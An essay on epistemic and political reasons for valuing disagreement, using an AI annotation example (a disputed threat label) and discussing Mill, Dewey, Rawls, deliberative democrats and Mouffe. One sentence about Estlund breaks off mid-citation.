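# Epistemic and Political Reasons for Valuing Disagreement, and Their Place in AI Research

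## Two kinds of reason for valuing disagreement

People disagree when they hold incompatible judgements on the same question. Philosophers and political theorists have often argued that a group should protect some of its disagreements, although many groups try to end them by voting, averaging or talking until one side gives way. The reasons for protecting disagreement are of two kinds, epistemic and political. Epistemic reasons concern knowledge. Disagreement can expose errors, improve the grounds for a belief or show people how sure they ought to be. Political reasons concern the terms on which people live together, such as equal standing or protection from someone else's unchecked power. Both kinds now appear in research on artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train and test AI systems on the judgements of many people, who do not always agree.

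To illustrate the difference, suppose a company wants software that detects threats in online posts. It pays annotators to label the examples the software will learn from, and five of them read the same message to a local councillor: "I know which bus you take home." Two call it a threat and three do not. The company could follow the majority, store the label "not a threat" and discard the two dissenting answers, or it could keep a record of the split.

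One reason to keep the disagreement is that the two annotators in the minority may have noticed something the other three missed. Perhaps they live in the councillor's town and remember an attack on her predecessor at a bus stop. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, point out that annotators of hate speech differ in experience and expertise as well as in interpretation, so a majority vote can discard the answers of the people who know most. Even if the two are wrong, a company that knows about the split can ask both sides for their reasons and end up with a better-argued label. Engineers who see that many similar posts divided the annotators also have reason to trust the finished software less on such posts.

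Other reasons for valuing disagreement are political and don't depend on accuracy. The company asked five people for their judgement and then discarded two of their answers. The councillor has to live with the label, and a record that two of the five annotators saw a threat gives her evidence for an appeal. The record also makes it harder for the company's moderators to do as they please and call the matter obvious. People who lose a decision may also put up with it more readily when the record includes their view.

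### Disagreement, contestation and diversity

Fazelpour and Fleisher use "rationale" to mean a set of reasons for promoting or realising a particular value. An epistemic rationale for disagreement ties it to knowledge, while a political rationale ties it to standing, legitimacy, freedom from domination or civil peace. People often use "disagreement" for two related things, so it helps to identify which one they value before asking which rationale applies.

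Contestation means openly challenging a judgement, a rule or a decision. The five annotators disagree without contesting anything if each works alone and never learns what the others answered. People can also contest something without disagreeing with it, as when a lawyer appeals against a ruling that she privately thinks correct, or a committee appoints one member to attack a plan that everybody supports. Diversity of perspectives means differences in experience, knowledge or ways of reasoning. It does not always produce disagreement, since a bus driver, a police officer and a councillor's assistant may all read the post as a threat despite their very different experience. Disagreement can also arise without such diversity, as when five colleagues of the same age, training and home town split three to two because the wording is ambiguous.

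Fazelpour and Fleisher themselves note that diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for disagreement. They also treat disagreeing as a separate source of benefits, because people who argue face to face expect reasons from one another and look for more evidence. If the company recruits a varied pool of annotators but has them label in isolation, it may gain from their varied knowledge but not from argument between them.

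### What the reasons are reasons for

Correct answers are the most obvious epistemic good. Better-justified beliefs are another, and it is possible to have either good without the other. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, observes that a justified true belief that it is raining is no more true than an unjustified one, although most people think it is the better belief to have. Similarly, annotators who guess the right label give the company a correct answer but no grounds for it.

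People are well calibrated when their degree of certainty matches how often they are right, which is different from being accurate. Suppose one moderator says "60 per cent sure" about each of a hundred posts and gets sixty right, while a colleague claims certainty about every post and gets ninety right. The colleague is more accurate, but the first moderator is better calibrated, and those confidence ratings are more useful for some purposes, such as deciding which posts to send to a human reviewer. If five people vote three to two that a post is not a threat, the split does not mean there is a 60 per cent probability that they are right. But recording only "not a threat" can make people more confident in the label than the divided vote justifies.

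Among the political goods, equal standing means that each person's judgement has the same claim to be heard. Legitimacy concerns whether a decision rightfully binds the people under it. Philosophers distinguish this from whether those people accept it, and Bobadilla notes in *Embracing Conflict* that an institution can govern effectively and enjoy public trust without any justification for what it does. Non-domination means that nobody is subject to another's unchecked power. Peaceful handling of conflict means that the losers keep arguing, voting and appealing rather than resorting to violence.

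The political reasons are also distinct, since an arrangement can satisfy one without satisfying another. A strict majority vote gives everyone equal standing but can leave a permanent minority dominated. An appeals board of appointed judges can check the majority's power even though most people have no seat on it. A truce between armed groups may keep the peace for years without any legitimacy. Defending disagreement "on political grounds" is therefore vague unless the writer specifies which grounds.

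### The test of the known answer

One way to tell the two kinds of reason apart is to ask whether a reason would still hold if the people deciding already knew the right answer. In the case of the post, suppose its author has admitted in a letter that he meant to frighten the councillor, and nobody doubts the letter.

Another reason to value the disagreement is that the two annotators may have seen something the three missed. This reason is epistemic, so it no longer applies once the company knows from the letter that the post was a threat and can correct the label.

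Compare the reason that each of the five has an equal claim to a hearing. The letter leaves it where it was. David Estlund, a political philosopher, made the general point in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), against the thought that economists should get more votes if they know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Being right about what the law should be does not by itself give anyone authority to make it, and some further principle has to connect the two. In Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*|

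According to the same argument, although some political decisions are better than others and some people know better which ones they are, that knowledge does not give them authority.

The economist Bryan Caplan was not persuaded by Estlund's argument. In his reply, Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), he wrote that "because I know best", when true, seems a more satisfactory ground for authority than "because there are more of us". Estlund has stated the same worry himself, that if some people know what everyone ought to do together, this looks like a strong reason to give them the power to see that it happens. The test shows which kind of reason is being offered, but it does not settle their disagreement, because a reason that still applies once the right answer is known can be weak.

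Some reasons pass only in part. One is that the company should keep the split because a decision binds people legitimately only after someone has heard and answered their objections. This reason appeals partly to results. Trejo-Mathys's *Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Authority and Legitimacy* describes accounts of democracy on which a procedure owes its legitimacy partly to its tendency to track a standard such as justice or the common good. The reason also appeals to the procedure itself, to who may speak and on what terms. Bobadilla places these views at two ends of a spectrum and says that defenders of public deliberation commonly stand somewhere between them. The letter removes the part about results but leaves the claim that the people under a decision have a right to a hearing, whatever the hearing would have turned up.

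For this test, an answer is "known" only when the people deciding have the answer, the grounds for it and a level of confidence that fits those grounds. Fazelpour and Fleisher hold that making hidden assumptions explicit and exposing them to scrutiny is worthwhile "regardless of downstream outcomes", and they call this value epistemic. If knowing the answer meant only having the correct label, their reason would survive the test and look political. Under the fuller definition, the scrutiny has already provided its epistemic benefit by the time the answer is known.

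The test sorts reasons for valuing a disagreement, and several reasons can apply to the same disagreement. The split over the councillor's post is worth keeping both because it may reveal something and because she could use it in an appeal. The subject of a dispute does not determine which kind of reason applies. A dispute about a plain fact, such as how many ballots a box contained, can matter a great deal for equal standing, and a dispute about values can bring out facts that one side had overlooked.

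The distinction also cuts across the one between instrumental value (being good as a means) and intrinsic value (being good in itself), because epistemic and political reasons can each involve either kind of value. People want knowledge both for its own sake and for its uses. Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who traces the interest in information to curiosity, as about the extinction of the dinosaurs, and to practical concerns, as when a patient wants a diagnosis. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) sets out a standard pattern of argument that makes a similar division within inquiry: if true belief is a goal of inquiry, then it has non-instrumental epistemic value, and whatever leads to it has instrumental epistemic value. Political reasons also divide this way, since people may owe each other a hearing as equals, or may grant one as an easy way to avoid a riot.

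### Whether the line holds

Several philosophers have given grounds for doubting that anyone can draw this line. Nancy Tuana, who has worked with climate researchers, studies what she calls coupled ethical-epistemic issues, in which a choice about evidence or method has ethical consequences that researchers may not notice. In *Coupled Ethical-Epistemic Analysis in Teaching Ethics*, Tuana (2015) gives the example of a debate among scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change over whether data on melting ice sheets were robust enough to include in sea-level projections. The scientists had to balance two epistemic values, robust evidence and predictive power. But leaving the data out might understate future sea-level rise, which would harm people on low-lying coasts.

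Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the idea to AI, arguing that unjustified suppression of relevant disagreement while a system is being built is a coupled risk, since it can make the system both less accurate and less fair. *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a study of annotation, likewise attributes "epistemic and ethical consequences" to flattening annotators' judgements. In the case of the post, one line of code that takes the majority label may discard the best-informed answer and silence the person who gave it.

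Epistemic and non-epistemic values can have linked consequences and still be clearly different, but Phyllis Rooney and Helen Longino doubted the difference itself. Rooney (1992), in *On Values in Science*, asked whether the distinction was useful at all. According to Heather Douglas's *Values in Science*, Rooney found episodes in the history of physics in which cultural or religious values had shaped what physicists took to be purely epistemic reasons for or against a theory. Longino argued that the usual list of epistemic values, which includes consistency, simplicity and scope, was arbitrary. She proposed others that seemed equally plausible, including novelty and attention to differences among individuals, and drew them from feminist criticism of science and a concern for social justice.

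Douglas's own work includes a case similar to that of the five annotators. Researchers gave rats various doses of dioxin, a contaminant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for cancerous changes. Toxicologists evaluated the slides in three rounds over twelve years and disagreed about some of them. Douglas argues that where the evidence leaves room for doubt, the consequences of each kind of error should affect how much evidence is enough. Likewise, two of the annotators may call the post a threat because they think missing a real threat is far worse than removing a clumsy joke, even though they agree with the other three about how likely it is that the author meant harm. Their seemingly factual disagreement would then be partly about what is at stake.

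The conference abstract *Political Disagreement and Epistemic Value* poses a more direct challenge, arguing that moral and political considerations can help determine the rational response to a disagreement. One of its examples is an allegation of sexual harassment in which the two sides disagree about what happened. Many people think the alleged victim's account should have priority, and the abstract attributes this partly to who is better placed to know and partly to a history of people discounting women's testimony. If that is right, some political considerations are also reasons for belief.

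These arguments weaken the idea that scientists can keep every social value out of their inferences. That idea requires a sharp boundary between the values scientists should admit and those they should exclude. Sorting reasons for valuing disagreement requires a much less precise distinction. Douglas herself allows that values can differ in purpose and emphasis even if no boundary between them is clear enough to support value-free science. Daniel Steel's *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* keeps the distinction while rejecting the value-free ideal. It defines epistemic values as those that promote the attainment of truths, either intrinsically or only in suitable circumstances. Steel places open discourse in the second group, so on this account the epistemic case for disagreement depends on whether it brings people closer to the truth in a given setting.

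The two kinds of reason also remain distinct in Tuana's coupled issues. In *How uncertainty interacts with ethical values in climate change research*, Helgeson, Parker and Tuana compare two ways of linking a flood to climate change. The "risk-based" method tests whether greenhouse gases changed the probability of such a flood, and the "storyline" method tests whether warming made this particular flood more intense. For the same flood, the answers can be "no" and "yes" without contradiction. Researchers choosing between the methods can consider how certain the results will be and what the public will make of them. The paper concludes that one can judge the epistemic and ethical merits separately, although a single choice settles both. Even the argument about harassment allegations relies on some such separation, since it asks people to balance the aim of true belief against a political aim,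 which requires them to tell the two apart.

Rooney's historical point still has some force. People can mistake a political preference for a finding about what helps knowledge, and anyone who claims that a particular disagreement is good for inquiry should expect to be asked for evidence. But that request makes sense only because the claim has its own conditions of success. Keeping the annotators' split succeeds epistemically if the company ends up with fewer wrong labels, better grounds for them, or more fitting confidence in them. It succeeds politically if the people concerned get an equal hearing, a usable way to challenge the result, or some similar protection. Either kind of success is possible without the other. For example, a company could use every three-to-two split to build a more accurate detector and never tell the councillor that two annotators had read the post as she did.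 Another company could publish every dissent and hear every appeal even if its annotators were only guessing.

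## How Mill and Dewey argued from knowledge to liberty and democracy

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill and the American philosopher John Dewey both drew political conclusions from claims about knowledge. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody has the right to silence an opinion, because everyone else would lose the chance to learn from it. Dewey argued, in books and essays written mainly between 1916 and 1939, that a society needs democracy to find out what its problems are and whether its remedies work.

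Mill opens his chapter on thought and discussion with a more directly political argument, that a free press protects people from corrupt or tyrannical rulers. He then sets it aside, because earlier writers had made it so often that he thought it needed no further defence. He was worried about cases where the government and the public agree in wanting to silence a dissenter. A safeguard against rulers who ignore the people is little use there. Mill needed a reason that could persuade the majority itself, so he pointed to what the majority would lose by silencing dissent.

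### Mill's four grounds

Mill begins with the possibility that the silenced opinion is true. Anyone who suppresses a true opinion takes away other people's chance to correct an error, so this part of his argument rests on the value of true belief. His examples are persecutors who were sincere and often admirable. Mill thought the court that condemned Socrates honestly found him guilty. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians, although Mill considered him the gentlest of rulers and one of the wisest men of his age. Mill concludes that anyone who wants to punish an opinion today would have to consider himself a better judge than Marcus Aurelius.

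More often, Mill thinks, the accepted opinion and the dissenting one each contain part of the truth, and people need both to get the whole truth. A dissenter can therefore be worth hearing even if he is wrong about most things. Mill thinks educated opinion in the eighteenth century was nearer the truth than Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked it. But Rousseau saw some things his contemporaries had missed, such as the value of a simple life and the corrupting effect of an artificial society.

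Mill argues that even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without justification. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he writes. He adds that people should hear objections from those who believe them, because a teacher's summary will be weaker. He exempts mathematics, where there is nothing to say on the wrong side, but not physics, where someone can always propose another explanation of the same facts.

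Mill's remaining argument is that people gradually forget what an opinion means when nobody challenges it. Disagreement preserves their understanding and its influence on how they live. He observes that Christians sincerely say the poor are blessed, yet hardly one in a thousand tests his own conduct by that belief. The early Christians, who had to defend their faith among hostile neighbours, understood much better what it committed them to.

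Mill relies on calibration throughout the chapter, though it is not on his list. He says people can be as confident as they are in Newton's physics only because anyone may question it. A belief that survives an open invitation to refute it is still not certain, but it deserves more confidence than one that nobody was allowed to challenge.

Some of these grounds require people who actually disagree, while others require only that someone argue the opposing case. People can't learn a truth they are missing unless somebody holds it. To keep their reasons and understanding fresh, they may need only a capable devil's advocate, and Mill recommends inventing opponents where none exist. He also expected and welcomed a decline in disagreement as knowledge grew, but he wanted everyone to remain free to reopen any question, even one that people had stopped arguing about.

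### From the value of discussion to a right to speak

Mill argues from these losses to a liberty of expression by covering every case. If the silenced opinion is true, people lose a truth. If it is partly true, they lose the part they were missing. If it is false, they come to understand the truth and the reasons for it less well. Silencing an opinion therefore always harms listeners and later generations as well as the speaker. Mill concludes that no government or public may do it, even when only one person disagrees with everyone else.

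This conclusion is stronger than its premises. People often give up some knowledge for other goods, as when a court seals the records of a child's case, and a loss that always occurs may still be small. Mill tries to justify the stronger conclusion by arguing that anyone who silences discussion assumes their own infallibility. By this he means deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling sure.

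That definition combines an epistemic reason with a political one. Suppose a censor knew the answer, and everyone already believed it on good grounds and fully understood it. None of Mill's four losses would occur, but the censor would still have decided for everybody else. Mill does not treat this as a separate wrong. He writes that the "peculiar evil" of silencing an opinion is that it robs the human race, and he gives much less weight to the private injury to the speaker.

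Mill's emphasis on listeners also takes his argument beyond a right against the state. He thought that social stigma silenced more people in the England of his day than the law did, because anyone who depended on others for a living could not risk offending them. Such stigma leads people to hide their opinions rather than give them up, and the public loses the benefit of hearing them. Mill adds that on the great open questions of politics, whichever view is in the minority deserves encouragement as well as toleration, because it represents interests that people are neglecting. A right to be left alone would not by itself give anyone a reason to offer that encouragement. Leslie Stephen agreed in *The Suppression of Poisonous Opinions* (1883) that people perform a public service when they say frankly what they think.

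### Stephen's objection and the reply from fallibility

Leslie's brother, the lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, attacked Mill on utilitarian grounds in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Like Mill, he judged rules by their effects on well-being. The editor Stuart Warner explains in Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* that Stephen valued liberty only as a means to the well-being of society. Stephen wrote that deciding the size and position of a hole in a water pipe requires knowing what the water is for. In his chapter on thought and discussion, he proposed comparing the advantages of compulsion and liberty case by case, without any general principle.

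On this view, the case for free speech depends on whether discussion actually leads people to the truth, and on whether the truth is worth what they give up to get it. Where discussion mostly spreads error, Mill's reasons for protecting it would no longer apply. Stephen also put the burden of proof on liberty's defenders, writing in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* that praise of liberty is either an appeal to passion or a hint at some very complicated claim that would take elaborate work to prove.

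Mill himself supplies evidence for the objection. He says that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a question that isn't self-evident. He admits that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and he places his hopes in the calmer bystanders. He also calls the claim that truth always defeats persecution a "pleasant" falsehood, pointing out that authorities put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. But if persecution can destroy truths, it can also destroy errors, and a government that silenced mainly errors might do some good. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), disliked much of Stephen's book but thought it contained the right arguments against Mill, who had tried to derive absolute rules from a utilitarian method that could not support them.

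Mill's best reply starts from an objection that he anticipated. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. According to the objection, the possibility of error should likewise not stop them from banning an opinion that they have good reason to think false and dangerous. Mill answers that there is a great difference between presuming an opinion true because nobody has managed to refute it and assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. People can keep arguing against a tax they dislike, and the government may learn that it was wrong, but a government that bans criticism of its opinion removes its means of learning this. A commentary on The Victorian Web reads Mill as trying to undercut the censor's claim to have good grounds.

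This reply depends only on the claim that people who forbid objections can't tell how well founded their own belief is, not on discussion reliably producing truth. It also applies to Stephen's comparison of advantages because, as Mill says, an opinion's harmfulness is as open to dispute as its truth. An official who weighs a book's harms against its benefits needs to hear from people who think it harmless. If most people judge badly, the official may well judge badly too.

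The reply also does not lead to paralysis, since Mill allows people to act on opinions that have survived open challenge. John Morley was one of the critics whom Stephen answered in his second edition, as The Spectator reported in February 1874. Morley held in *On Compromise* that a person can be earnestly convinced of something and still sense that they may be mistaken.

But the argument from fallibility shows only that somebody must be free to object, which falls short of complete liberty for everyone. Mill describes a Catholic practice that partly meets this condition. Trusted clergy could read heretical books in order to answer them, while lay people needed special permission. Mill replies that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to show that it isn't, and that books the educated read will reach everyone else anyway. He adds that Protestants believe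 each person is responsible for choosing a religion and can't pass that responsibility to a teacher. This last reply concerns who should decide, whether or not the clergy are right, and Mill needs something like it to explain why lay people should hear the arguments for themselves. Stephen was right that the benefits of discussion alone don't justify an absolute rule, but he gave too little weight to who would make the exceptions and how anyone would discover that they had made them badly.

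### Dewey's account of democracy as inquiry

Even if Mill's argument succeeds, it supports free speech under any form of government, not democracy in particular, since a king could hear every objection and still make every decision himself. Dewey defended democracy by asking what citizens know that their rulers do not. He was arguing against the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had claimed in the 1920s that ordinary citizens were too confused about public affairs to direct them and that a "responsible administrator" knew better.

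Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Matthew Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?*, quotes Dewey's warning that experts who become a specialised class are "shut off from knowledge of the needs which they are supposed to serve". On this view, administrators become less competent once they stop hearing from the people they administer.

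Dewey's idea of inquiry explains what officials should do with what they hear. People inquire when something goes wrong and their habits no longer help them. They identify the problem, try a change and see whether the trouble has gone. Dewey thought we should develop both policies and values this way. *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* (Fuerstein, 2019) illustrates this with Dewey's history of the idea of freedom. In the late eighteenth century, people suffered under overbearing monarchs, and freedom from interference was a good answer. As markets and mass production grew, the need to survive in the market limited many people, so freedom from interference did less for them. Redistribution and state intervention then emerged as a new hypothesis about how to improve people's lives.

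Complaints reveal that a problem exists and, after a policy takes effect, show whether it worked. Suppose a town removes some bus stops to make the service faster. The engineers' timings improve, but some older passengers can't walk to the next stop and no longer travel. The timings do not record these passengers, so the council will learn of the problem only if they complain. Fuerstein reads elections, civil liberties and public debate as channels for this kind of information.

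Mill's dissenter has an opinion that may be true. Dewey's complainant, the passenger who can no longer reach the bus, may have no opinion about transport policy, but she can offer its effect on her own life as evidence. Dewey also cares more than Mill does here about who holds power, because officials can listen to a complaint and ignore it. As Fuerstein puts it, democracy gives people levers for changing things as well as a chance to speak.

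### The dispute over whether Dewey has an epistemic argument

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to an argument for democracy. The philosophers Hilary and Ruth Anna Putnam found in Dewey an "epistemological justification" of democracy, and Elizabeth Anderson later built on his experimentalism. Robert Westbrook, one of Dewey's biographers, wrote that nobody could find a logical argument for democracy in Dewey's extensive writings on logic. Cheryl Misak, a historian of pragmatism, thinks Dewey struggled to explain to a sceptic why his conception of democracy was valuable. Festenstein concedes that Dewey never set out the argument in one place, and reconstructs it from scattered remarks as four claims, each broader than the last.

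The narrowest argument is Dewey's reply to Lippmann that experts who claim to serve public needs defeat their own purpose if they exclude the public. This works only against experts who want to serve those needs. It also doesn't rule out experts learning about the needs in some other way, such as a survey.

A wider claim is that hierarchy damages everyone's knowledge. Poor people lack the time and access they need to acquire ideas, while privileged people come to believe convenient stories, for instance that the poor are to blame for their own misery because they are lazy. A survey designed by people who believe such stories is unlikely to correct them, so the claim about hierarchy is harder to evade than the reply to Lippmann. But Dewey's statement that "all special privilege" narrows a person's outlook is very general and needs more evidence than he gives.

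The third claim is that people inquire to solve problems, and that inquiry of any kind succeeds only through experiment. Experiment requires people to be open to evidence from any source and willing to revise any assumption. Dewey identifies this openness with democracy, so anyone who wants inquiry to succeed has a reason to support democracy. The argument's weak point is the word "democracy", which for Dewey meant a way of living together and not just a form of government. If it means openness, the conclusion follows easily but does not show that all adults should have the vote. To support universal suffrage, Dewey still has to show that it makes inquiry more open than the alternatives would.

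The broadest claim is about Dewey's democratic ideal, in which each person's development and everyone's share in governing go together. Under this ideal, excluding people from discussion is undemocratic in itself, as well as a cause of bad decisions. Festenstein stresses that Dewey does not present the ideal as neutral. Dewey accepts that a burglar can become a better burglar, and he has no proof that treating other people as equals would serve the burglar's interests better.

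Given these four claims, the sceptics look partly right. Dewey has an argument for people who want to solve shared problems, and for officials who say they do. But he gives little reason to agree to someone who benefits from a hierarchy and doesn't mind what the hierarchy prevents them from learning. Misak's criticism therefore stands, although few rulers openly take that position.

Some critics also object that treating politics as inquiry leaves out power and conflict. Festenstein answers that Dewey supported the Pullman railway strikers in 1894 and called discussion a weak reed to rely on for reorganising society. Dewey thought that the interests of finance and of unemployed workers really clashed, and that violence came from a failure to bring the clash into the open where people could judge it. Here the epistemic reason supports a political one, because a society that understands its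 conflicts has a better chance of handling them peacefully, though Dewey did not claim that understanding would make them disappear.

### Success without an independent truth

Fuerstein argues that, for Dewey, a policy succeeds if people across society would go on endorsing its results after living with them, given good information and time to reflect. Citizens today may misjudge how they would feel about a change once they had experienced it, so they can be wrong about whether a policy would succeed. But nobody can find the correct answer without considering citizens' attitudes, because those attitudes are part of what makes it correct. On this reading, Dewey differs from most epistemic democrats, who hold that political questions have correct answers that don't depend on what citizens think, and that democracy tends to find them.

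Fuerstein's main example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Americans opposed it by 60 per cent to 31 in 2004 and supported it by 61 to 31 in 2019, though the rational arguments for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s. He argues that opinion shifted because gay Americans made their grievances public, protections spread step by step, and other people found out what it was like to live with them. Some earlier opposition had also rested on the mistaken belief that the children of same-sex couples would suffer. Mill thought that people needed discussion to interpret experience, but in Fuerstein's account discussion could not persuade anyone until people had new experience.

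If this reading is right, experts cannot replace the public, however much they know. Economists may favour a universal basic income for workers displaced by automation, but in Fuerstein's view this treats the problem mainly as lost income. The workers may also have lost a sense of purpose or a community, and experts would not discover this without them. The reading also makes it hard to ask whether people would still deserve a hearing if the right answer were already known, because on Dewey's account nobody can fully know the answer until the people affected have lived with the result.

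The standard has two difficulties. First, people can get used to bad arrangements, so their later approval may show only that they have adapted. Fuerstein guards against this by counting people's satisfaction only if it lasts once they are informed and have reflected. But someone has to judge when people are well enough informed, and Dewey thought that privilege distorts such judgements. Second, a policy might leave nine people in ten content and the tenth much worse off, and experience can't show how much the tenth person's objection should count. Dewey's answer comes from his democratic ideal, which requires social arrangements to allow every individual's full development. That ideal is a moral commitment, and he needs it before he can decide whether the experiment has worked.

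## Political reasons that set truth aside, from Rawls to Mouffe

Dewey's case for democracy depended on a moral ideal as well as on claims about inquiry. From the mid-1980s, several leading political theorists tried to defend people's freedom to disagree on moral and political grounds alone. They appealed to legitimacy, respect, civil peace or protection from power, and mostly avoided claiming that disagreement leads to the truth. Their motives were practical as well as philosophical. Citizens who disagree about religion and morality also disagree about how to find the truth about them, so an argument that relies on one answer will not persuade people who give another.

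### Rawls and reasonable pluralism

In *Justice As Fairness* (1985), the American philosopher John Rawls wanted his account of justice to avoid "claims to universal truth" and claims about the essential nature of persons. He proposed to apply the principle of toleration "to philosophy itself". Religious toleration requires a state not to base its laws on the doctrine of one church, and Rawls extended this requirement to controversial philosophical doctrines.

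Rawls gave the full argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993), beginning with what he called reasonable pluralism. When people are free to think for themselves, they arrive at different religions, moralities and views of life, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes this pluralism as "effectively permanent" in modern societies. Bias and ignorance explain some of the disagreement, but Rawls thought that much of it would remain even among people who reasoned carefully and in good faith, because of what he called the burdens of judgement. The evidence on hard questions is complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently, and many moral and political concepts are vague in difficult cases. Each person's whole experience of life affects how she weighs evidence and values. There are often good moral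 reasons on both sides, and no society has room for every value.

Suppose a parliament is debating whether to allow assisted dying. A nurse has watched patients die in pain, and a disabled campaigner has heard doctors underestimate how much people like her value their lives. They may read the same studies and reach opposite conclusions without either reasoning badly.

Rawls then argued that if free people will always disagree in this way, a government could unite them behind one religion or philosophy only by oppressing them. In a democracy, political power belongs to all citizens as free and equal people, so they should use it, at least on constitutional fundamentals, only in ways they could all reasonably be expected to endorse. A law that rests on the truth of one religion fails this condition even if the religion is true. Citizens can still reach an "overlapping consensus", in which each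 supports the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own beliefs.

In *Facing Diversity* (1990), the philosopher Joseph Raz called this approach "epistemic abstinence" because Rawls declined to claim that his theory of justice was true. Raz thought nobody could hold this position consistently, since recommending a theory of justice means recommending it as true or at least well founded. According to *Public Reason as a Basis of Political Culture in Liberal Democracies*, Raz concluded that such a theory must be founded on some objective values.

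*A Defense of Truth-Abstinence in Political Liberalism* replies on Rawls's behalf to Raz and other critics who think political justification requires truth. A more limited objection is harder to answer. Rawls can remain silent about the truth of most doctrines, but not about the principle that power over free and equal citizens requires a justification they could accept. If that principle were false, it would be unclear why anyone should obey it. Rawls can concede this and lose little, because the principle concerns how citizens should treat one another and does not imply that disagreement helps them know more.

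Because the burdens of judgement are a claim about knowledge, they raise the question of why a believer shouldn't write into law what she is convinced is true. One possible answer is that she should be less convinced because equally careful people disagree with her. Rawls rejected this answer, saying that the burdens of judgement were not an argument for scepticism. Thomas Nagel proposed that claims used in public justification must meet a higher standard than people's private beliefs. Raz and Brian Barry objected that this leaves the believer in an incoherent position. In a conference paper reviewing the exchange, Caleb Althorpe argues that people can have strong epistemic grounds not to enforce a belief without having to separate the belief from truth. Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, advises political liberals to take no position on how disagreement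 between equally competent people should affect their confidence.

Edenberg's advice suits Rawls's argument, in which the believer's restraint comes from what she owes her fellow citizens. The burdens of judgement have the smaller role of explaining why her opponents need not be foolish or dishonest, and so why she owes them a justification at all. Rawls therefore relies on a claim about what causes disagreement, but not on any claim that it is beneficial. If centuries of argument about religion had taught nobody anything, his case against a state church would be just as good. But unlike Mill, who thought minority opinions deserved encouragement, Rawls gives people a reason only to tolerate disagreement, not to want more of it.

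### Exchanging reasons as a mark of respect

Deliberative democrats hold that political decisions should come from public reasoning among free and equal citizens, not just from counting votes. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, report that early deliberative democrats, probably under Rawls's influence, valued deliberation mainly because it expressed respect and equality. Others valued it because it let people air grievances, understand one another or build community.

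The argument from respect starts with the fact that a law binds the people who voted against it. A majority that forces them to obey without explanation treats them merely as obstacles. It treats them as people who can judge for themselves when it offers reasons they could accept and when it listens to their reply. Joshua Cohen therefore asked citizens to defend and criticise institutions in terms that others, as free and equal, have reason to accept. Seyla Benhabib, following Jürgen Habermas, held that all participants in such a discussion must have the same chance to speak and to question others, and must be free to challenge the agenda and the rules of the discussion. Someone who objects to a law has these rights because she is an equal, whether or not her objection improves the law.

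In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the idea to disputes that discussion fails to resolve. They asked citizens to justify their positions while rejecting as little as possible of what their opponents believe. Supporters of assisted dying, for example, could agree to spend more on palliative care and let doctors refuse to take part.

Some early deliberative democrats did make claims about knowledge. Estlund and Landemore trace the idea of epistemic democracy to a 1986 article in which Cohen treated votes as expressing beliefs about which policies are correct. They also cite Habermas's point that people wouldn't exchange reasons unless they thought there was something to figure out.

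This point also applies to the argument from respect. If a minister listened politely to objectors for three hours, having already decided that nothing they said could change her mind, most of them would feel insulted if they found out. Listening is respectful largely because it treats the speaker as someone who may be right or may know something the listener doesn't. The argument from respect therefore depends on the assumption that citizens can learn from one another. This assumption is modest, since it doesn't imply that they often do, or that they make better decisions than experts would.

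### Mouffe's enemies and adversaries

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe accused both Rawls and Habermas of trying to protect politics from the disagreement they claimed to accept. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2000) describes Rawls as leaving irreconcilable views of life in the private realm and looking for a public consensus on justice. Habermas, in her account, separates questions about the good life from questions of justice, which he thinks impartial argument can settle. Mouffe thinks Rawls and Habermas were both right in their criticisms of each other, and she uses those criticisms to argue that neither boundary holds. Habermas complained that Rawls's idea of a reasonable person involves disputed claims about rationality and truth, and Rawls replied that Habermas's supposedly neutral procedure has moral commitments built into it.

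Mouffe argues that values such as liberty and equality conflict and that reason cannot settle their order of importance. Any political settlement must therefore adopt one interpretation of them and exclude others. The settlement prevails because its supporters have enough power, and it lasts only while they keep that power. She calls this dominance "hegemony". In her view, people who describe the settlement as a rational consensus hide what it excludes and avoid responsibility for having made a choice.

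Mouffe also thinks that people form groups by contrast with other groups, so every "us" needs a "them". In her view, politics can't abolish this opposition, but it can change how people treat the other side. Enemies try to destroy each other, while adversaries fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Mouffe calls the struggle between enemies antagonism and the struggle between adversaries agonism, after the Greek word for a contest, and she thinks democratic politics should aim to turn antagonism into agonism. Adversaries need some common ground, which for Mouffe is a commitment to liberty and equality, but they disagree about what these require. She compares changing sides to a conversion.

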